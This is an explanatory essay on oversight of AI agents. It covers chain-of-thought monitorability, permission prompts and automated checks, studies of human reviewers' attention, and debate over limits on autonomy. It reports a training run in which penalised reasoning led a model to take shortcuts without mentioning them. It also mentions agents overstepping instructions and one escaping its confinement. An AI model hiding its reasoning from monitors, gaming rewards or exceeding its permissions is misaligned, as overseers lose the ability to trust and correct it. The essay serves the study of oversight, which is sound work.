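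Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

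These percentages have different bases. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 solutions contain 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that shortcuts rise by 26% to 126, matching the rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts then rise from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fall only from 89 to 80. Shortcut-related words thus fell much more than mentioned shortcuts did, perhaps because the remaining mentions became shorter or vaguer.

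In a similar Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to whatever assigned the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the decline. However, this compares only two runs, one of them small, and other models may respond more or less strongly.

Suppose honest work on a hard task earns 6 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, but a penalty of 8 applies if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The shortcut then earns 2 points if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so it can make the reasoning less informative without making the work more honest. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive. Dragan and Popa present the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a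 model writes in its reasoning.

The same conflict can arise whenever a reader's approval shapes an explanation. Suppose a traffic authority trains its system to write explanations that engineers rate highly. Engineers may give a low rating to a sentence like "The controller has little experience with traffic like this", because it makes the system look unreliable. Training would then tend to remove the sentence that would best help them judge when to step in. Google's run used a penalty rather than ratings, so it supports this prediction only indirectly. But in both cases the text is rewarded for its effect on whoever scores it, regardless of whether it is true.

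If developers don't train a system to make its reasoning readable, the reasoning may be long, untidy or hard for users to follow. Developers can have a separate program summarise it, but the summary is another explanation written afterwards, and it may also leave something out.

### What partly faithful reasoning is good for

Overseers may not need a model's reasoning to match its internal calculations exactly. Young describes a weaker standard, which requires only that the reasoning correlate with the behaviour that matters for safety. Similarly, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour is imperfect, like every other known method of oversight, but promising enough to use alongside the others.

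Google's figures support this, even though they come from a run that went wrong. If the reasoning never mentions a shortcut the model didn't take, then in the example with 1,000 solutions, 911 have no mention of a shortcut at the start of training, and 11 of those (1.2%) contain one. At the end, 920 have no mention, and 46 of those (5%) contain a shortcut. A reader who finds no mention still has some reason for confidence, since 12.6% of all solutions contain shortcuts by then, but the remaining risk is about four times what it was at the start.

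Repetition also helps. If a model has a 36.4% chance of not mentioning each shortcut, independently of the others, it will leave out three in a row only about 5% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because some influences go unmentioned much more often than others. In Young's tests, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation only 13.9% of the time. At that rate, three in a row would go unmentioned 64% of the time.

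An agent's mention of something in its reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of a mention. If an agent writes that it is about to skip a test, the user has good reason to stop it, but the absence of such a remark doesn't justify approving an irreversible action.

Whether this kind of oversight keeps working depends partly on how well models can control their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was low across the leading reasoning models, which makes them less likely to tailor their reasoning for a monitor. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, scoring high on the same kind of test, which did not exist when Google released the model.

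By November, the outlook was less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over the reasoning they do write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as they become more capable. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers saw less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties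 that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

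H is uncertainty in bits. If a light uses two plans equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about the plan. Reasoning that always reveals the plan removes that bit, and reasoning that fits both plans equally well removes none of it. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so hiding a shortcut from the monitor doesn't increase a model's reward.

Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them after training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can be informative about the output without being faithful. If a traffic light's reasoning mentions rain before every long green and at no other time, a reader can predict the long greens perfectly and still be wrong about what causes them.

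Checking whether an explanation gives the real cause of a behaviour requires evidence from outside the explanation. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because the solutions showed signs of them. For an AI agent, similar evidence could come from a tamper-proof log of the commands it ran and the files it changed.

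## Do people keep control when the system does most of the work?

People can feel less in control of a system and still prefer it to one that leaves more decisions to them. In 2003 Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three kinds of mobile phone service. With personalisation, users specify how the phone should behave in a given situation, such as going silent at times they have chosen. Passive context-aware services show users what the phone has sensed, such as the start of a meeting, and let them decide what to change. Active context-aware services make the change themselves, for example by silencing the phone when it detects a meeting.

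Participants preferred both kinds of context-aware service to personalisation, even though they felt less in control with them. Barkhuus and Dey, who had expected them to prefer personalisation, concluded that people accept a large degree of autonomy as long as the service is useful enough to make up for the lost control. Nova's *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* quotes a warning from the same paper that people who like an active service at first may become frustrated and eventually turn it off.

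Feeling in control is also a poor sign that people can stop unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants gave permission by one of three methods and reported high control with all three, although one method let through many more of the unrequested actions. Researchers therefore have to measure what people notice and stop, as well as how much control they feel they have.

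### Left with the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators of industrial plants can lose control without anyone taking it away. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody has managed to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. To take over, operators need practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of the process, and they get both from running it themselves. When the automation works better, they run the process less often and are less prepared to take over.

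A traffic engineer who hasn't worked out a signal plan for five years may have to do so when a detector breaks. Schmeck's static degree of autonomy, α, would not reflect this lack of practice, because the engineer can still choose from as many settings as before.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see what happens as machines take over more of a task. With more automation, people and machines together did better in routine operation, and people's workload fell somewhat. But people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely once the automation moved from helping people analyse information to selecting actions, as adaptive traffic lights and AI agents do.

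Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later questioned whether this trade-off occurs in complex workplaces. They studied professional operators running a simulated nuclear power plant and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Experienced crews with regular training may keep skills that other people lose, so the laboratory results may apply less to them. Users of AI agents are often more like the laboratory participants, because few of them practise for when the agent goes wrong.

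### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest test of people's attention to an AI agent comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before it runs a command. In auto mode, a separate classifier program checks the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

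In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

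People blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply the following overlap between the two.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring the testers' approval as well as the check's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers were also less likely to catch a command that the check missed (about 5%) than one it blocked (about 15%).

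Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue or habit is a likely reason for the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the decline may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

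The testers also had no stake in the code, and someone whose own files were at risk might have read the prompt more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say how much the result would differ in real work. Anthropic has a commercial interest as well, since an agent that stops less often is more useful to customers. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes.

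A more basic limitation is that the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which an automated check is well suited to catch. Many real mistakes are dangerous only because the user didn't want them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

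In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The user knows whether they meant to allow that, but the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. The paid testers had little chance to use this advantage because they were not working on their own projects.

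The experiment suggests that very few people stay attentive when nearly every prompt is harmless. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, so the experiment doesn't show that the automated check is better than an attentive user.

### What happens in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many were clicking by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts were probably for safe commands, which weakens that explanation. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%.

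Users' settings are clearer evidence that many do not want to decide each case. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Some of these users may work in isolated environments where mistakes do little harm. The others have given up approving actions in advance, and do not necessarily watch more closely afterwards.

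Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

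The gap is consistent with the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm.

The flagging alone could also create a gap. Suppose that each mode produced ten harmful sessions, but the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% (10/159) in manual mode and 2.4% (10/417) in auto mode. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning the modes at random and counting the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

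### Careful checks that miss the fault

People can also lose control while checking an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the tests that participants had to run. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

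Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). Carelessness alone doesn't explain why they left the rest unfixed, because they did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 in other ways, such as by reading the code.

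One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, participants had to think of a specific way the code could be wrong. For example, a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the result should have been zero.

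Participants were usually confident even when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures with a rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of failure, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern holds, a single success may be enough to restore people's trust, which is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable system.

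Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People therefore seem to need skill in the task itself to oversee an agent, and they get less practice at the task when the agent does it.

### Do people oversee plans better than single actions?

Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. If this means people pay more attention to plans, designers could ask them to approve goals and methods but let the system handle the individual steps. Devin, a coding agent described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, already asks users to approve a plan and, later, the finished code changes.

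The two rejection rates alone can't show where people are more attentive. The rate depends on how many proposals are faulty as well as on how many faults people notice:

rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of proposals that the user should reject, d is the share of those that the user does reject, and f is the share of good proposals that the user rejects by mistake. Suppose that, for both plans and commands, users reject 60% of bad proposals (d = 0.6) and no good ones (f = 0). If 65% of plans need changes, users will reject 0.65 × 0.6 = 39% of them. If 5% of commands are unwanted, users will reject 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. Equal attention to plans and commands could therefore produce the rates that Anthropic reports.

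Plans probably need changes more often than commands do. A request like "add a login page" leaves many choices open, and users often first see how the agent has made those choices when they read the plan. They may also change their minds after reading it. Rejecting a plan can simply be a way to ask for another draft, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way.

In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced users of coding agents described drafting plans with the agent, questioning its choices and dividing the work into small, testable parts. They did this partly because changing a design is easier than repairing finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps partly because they gave it small tasks, so a glance or a final review was often enough. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and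 watching so little would be riskier with agents that work for hours.

Other practitioners watch more closely. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step. Participants tended to supervise the agent less as they became more confident in it. One interviewee said that following its reasoning too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

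An agent may not follow the plan that the user approved. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did less to help people correct those that occurred. This suggests that planning helps mainly by steering the agent at the start. Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, supports later checks as well. It found that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know, see and control enough to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

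Yan's experiment tested another way of moving decisions to a higher level, in which users write rules before the agent starts. One group had to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

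| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passes some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the second row also measures people's decisions. The group with its own rules did worse than the group that approved every action, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the group with its own rules and the second group was less certain after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

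For most rules, participants decided nothing in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because someone approved them when asked. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rules, and the four categories were too broad to separate a wanted purchase from an unwanted one.

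People who wrote their own rules also approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already taken precautions. The data can't confirm this, because the rules group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

People probably contribute more when they review a plan than when they approve their hundredth command of the day, because a plan involves choices they understand and care about. But there is no good evidence that they are better at spotting danger in plans than in individual commands. Researchers could test this by hiding the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. Without such a test, it would be unwise to let approval of a plan replace every later check on irreversible actions.

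### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that current designs fail to support oversight and also that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who use an agent gradually lose the attention and skill they need to oversee it.

The argument is that users are expected to supervise an agent while trying to finish a task. They are supposed to judge whether each step is safe, follow a long record of tool calls and reasoning, and foresee the consequences. Interfaces rarely help with this, so people take shortcuts. For example, even experienced developers may assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. Over time, people who do less of the work themselves also get less practice at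 spotting mistakes in it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well and train it on them. Tired overseers approve fluent, confident summaries without much thought, so this training could favour summaries that are easy to skim. Later overseers would then see even less that might make them stop and think. In Google's training run, a penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts more than the shortcuts themselves, which shows that training can make an agent's text less informative. The full loop, from tired users' approvals to agents that are harder to oversee, is still a prediction.

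The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they might recover after a night's sleep. Dissanayake's participants improved, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. The improvement may have come from practice or from seeing the results of their first three solutions before the last three tasks.

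As evidence of lasting skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The drop is consistent with a decline in the doctors' skill, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could have contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may mean only that they put less effort into the essay, not that they lost the ability to write one.

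Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections:

- People may adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions while a complicated plan is running. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.
- Better explanations and records may solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people still need attention and skill to use them.
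- Better training of the agents may make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliable agents, and that training based on users' preferences can reward the fluency and agreeableness that lead people to stop checking.

The reply about adaptation has the weakest support. Dissanayake's results suggest that people can get better at choosing what to check within a single session. But users of real agents rarely find out which hidden defects they missed, so they get little of the feedback that may have made this learning possible.

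### What might keep people attentive and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy and recommend combining them. Developers would build the first two into agents, and employers would provide most of the others.

| Remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or answer a question about their assumptions before approving |
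| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need a person, groups related changes for review and leaves routine checks to software |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer tracks how long reviews take and plants known errors to see whether people catch them |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts |
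| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving and get credit for careful work |

The evidence for friction is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on agents' plans. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

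People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans and drafts than people who considered changes. But their rate did not differ reliably from that of people given no extra questions, the comparison a designer would care about most. An analysis that adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Extra questions may still help with plans, but Ghosh and colleagues have not shown that they do.

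Decision design has stronger support, at least where software takes over the checking. Anthropic's experiment shows that an automated check can catch many dangerous commands that people approve. The check also leaves people fewer prompts to answer. Interfaces that only make review easier have helped less. The interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Yan's results suggest that users need help writing rules that decide cases. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule that allows messages to that person only.

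Employers can monitor attention by planting errors, which is how the vendor tested Anthropic's paid testers. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Planted errors test directly whether someone is still looking, and they are more reliable than indirect signs. Dissanayake and colleagues found that time spent and pauses in typing distinguished the tasks in which people fixed a hidden defect. Eye movements did not do so reliably, and heart and breathing measurements did not do so at all. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops being useful once people work to improve their score. For example, reviewers who know that their employer tracks reading time can leave the prompt open without reading it.

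The case for training and role design rests mostly on plausible arguments. In one study, advanced programmers found more hidden defects than beginners. This supports giving the work to people with the right skills, but the study did not test whether practice without AI preserves those skills. In earlier research, paid participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for accuracy, which gives some reason to expect that incentives matter.

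For scheduling, Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research into vigilance. William Helton and Paul Russell found in 2015 that a rest during a monitoring task helped people more than switching to another task, which supports giving people breaks rather than rotating them between tasks. Occasionally returning work to people may also help. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Those who briefly took back manual control were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards.

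This last remedy suits adaptive systems because it addresses both attention and skill. It also becomes more important as automated checks improve, because a check that spares people a hundred routine prompts leaves them fresher for the next difficult one but with less recent practice at judging prompts. A traffic authority could ask its engineers to set the signals by hand for an hour each month, with a faulty detector hidden in the network. They could do this in a simulator if the streets are too busy.

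## Should there be a ceiling on autonomy?

Regular practice may keep an engineer able to step in, but it doesn't settle how much control the engineer should hand over. Some researchers would forbid the highest degree of autonomy. Organic computing lets a system make any number of detailed decisions as long as people keep control of its goals, limits and off switch. With AI agents, it has become more common to argue that people should write the rules and software should check individual actions against them.

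### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades AI agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines.

| Kind of agent | What the model decides | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
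| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Each step down the table moves control from people to the system. It also makes the system's behaviour harder to foresee, because actions that are safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. At the last step, the agent can write code that bypasses the limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in this step, so they conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, though they accept agents that leave people some control.

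They reached this view by reviewing product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and judging how autonomy affects fourteen values. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy, while benefits for efficiency and helpfulness can grow too. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, so their analysis gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't show how steeply it rises.

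Whether handing over control adds risk also depends on who would otherwise do the work. An engineer who leaves a signal plan unchanged for ten years causes jams that an adaptive light would avoid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the view that AI could make up for human error, and reply that people should keep some control even over a far more capable system. This is reasonable because a system just short of full autonomy could provide most of the same benefit. But their argument supports only a ceiling near the top of the table, and many worrying systems are below that.

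It is also unclear where the ceiling is. The table puts any agent that writes and runs new code in the last row, and coding agents now do this every day. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent stays below the ceiling as long as it can't escape the environment its developers confine it to. The second definition is more practical as a rule, but it depends on the confinement holding. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from such an environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

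### Free in the details, bound by goals and limits

Tomforde and colleagues also reject full autonomy, but their motto for organic computing is "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" and they set no limit on how many detailed decisions a system may take over. The argument for this is that people care about details only as a means to results. Someone who can change the goal, tighten the limits or stop the system can correct any result they dislike, so they lose nothing that matters by handing over more of the details.

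Letting a system decide how to meet a user's goal works well for a traffic light, whose possible actions differ only in who waits and for how long. With an AI agent, the means can matter as much as the result. An agent that has to free up space on a computer could compress old files, delete them or move them to a stranger's server. All three achieve the goal, and to rule out the unacceptable methods, the user would have to think of them all beforehand.

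The argument also assumes the stop works in time. In the off-switch game, a system that is certain of its objective gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, so the switch has to be out of its reach. Stopping an agent also doesn't restore a file it has deleted. People who no longer handle the details may lose the knowledge they need to set sensible goals, a danger Mitchell and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper on oversight. So the case for unlimited autonomy in details is strongest when a system has a closed set of actions and its mistakes show up before the damage is permanent.

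### Software checks the actions, people write the rules

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. If people are the weaker check, asking them to approve every action adds little safety and takes attention they could use elsewhere. But people know what they want, while the software has to guess. This suggests that people should set the rules and leave most individual actions to automated checks.

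Several recent proposals follow this reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says people can't approve every action in a long chain and should instead make decisions at set points based on an action's risk and reversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends automated checks and restricted permissions to keep an agent's important actions within limits that people can assess. Security specialists have moved toward similar views, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

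*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how this could work in software. Agents do routine work without approval inside a declared "envelope" of permitted behaviour, but certain actions always require review. An agent that is uncertain can ask for human input, but its request goes to a coordinating program, so software decides whether a person is consulted and what happens if no one is.

Writing the rules is hard, as participants in Yan's experiment found when they mostly chose to be asked later. People also disagree about what the rules should forbid. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement matters little if an agent serves one person, who can apply their own standard, but a company has to decide whose standard its agents follow.

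Even a good rule may not capture what the user meant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a command can be valid and still not do what the user intended. For example, an automated check can confirm that an agent is allowed to delete files in a folder but fail to detect that the user meant a different folder.

The Singapore Consensus also proposes relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. A clean record proves less than it seems to, however. If an agent has made no serious mistake in n independent actions, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as:

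upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 actions without a failure, the agent could still have a failure rate of three in 1,000. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 actions would take about 30,000 actions without a failure. The record also covers only the system's past behaviour, so an adaptive system that has since changed its behaviour would have to earn at least part of its autonomy again.

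### Thousands of actions and one supervisor

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions an hour. A supervisor who needs ten seconds per action can review 360 an hour, so the company would need 556 supervisors to review all 200,000. Approving a plan for each agent takes less time, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command.

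A supervisor could review a random sample instead. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the supervisor recognises every harmful action in the sample, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one in an eight-hour day. By the end of that day, the system will have taken about 1,600 harmful actions. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system has a problem, and it may be enough if people can undo the damage, but it does not protect against a single irreversible mistake.

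Some harms don't appear in any individual action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that advises people on their finances or health. If an attacker takes it over, each piece of advice may still look helpful while the agent gradually steers the user's choices by what it emphasises and when. A person or automated check that examines each message separately would miss this, so someone or something also has to review the agent's behaviour over weeks.

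These problems rule out having people approve every action, but they don't show that automated checks should replace approval. A supporter of a ceiling can draw the opposite conclusion, that people shouldn't delegate more than they can follow. The company could let its agents take any number of reversible actions but only as many irreversible ones as its supervisors can properly review. This would limit the damage the agents can do without anyone having to agree on how autonomous they are. The drawback is delay, which is usually acceptable when a company deletes customer records but would make an airbag useless.

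### Overruling a better decision-maker

Letting people keep the final say can make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

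Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When there are only two possible answers, as with the reviews, overruling the AI corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. If people overrule a share o of the AI's answers, and a share w of those were wrong, accuracy changes by:

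change = o × (2w − 1)

Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. If people overruled 20% of its verdicts on the reviews, and 40% of those were wrong, accuracy would fall by 4 percentage points, which matches the drop in the table. Accuracy would fall even though these people were better than chance at spotting errors, since the AI was wrong in only 27% of all cases.

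The pattern holds for more recent AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. In these papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of dividing decisions between them, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

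Having the final say doesn't reliably protect people from the AI's mistakes either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists were right in roughly 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in only 20% to 45% when it was wrong. Experience reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

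This supports letting the more competent party decide, but with two limits. The first is that the formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, even when the stakes differ. In the earlier folder example with no backup, an unwanted deletion counted as a loss of 30 and a wanted one as a gain of 1, so blocking deletions is worthwhile if more than 1 in 31 of the blocked ones, about 3%, were unwanted. Someone who would make the overall results worse by taking over every decision may therefore still be useful with a veto over irreversible actions.

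The other limit is that the experiments had a clear standard for a better decision, because the researchers knew which reviews were fake. At an intersection, a controller may be much better than the engineer at reducing average delay, but the city may care more about bus passengers or the longest wait on the side street. An engineer who overrules the controller to help the buses will increase average delay, but that isn't an error if the city wants the buses helped. Tracking, one of the conditions for meaningful human control, requires the system to respond to reasons like the city's.

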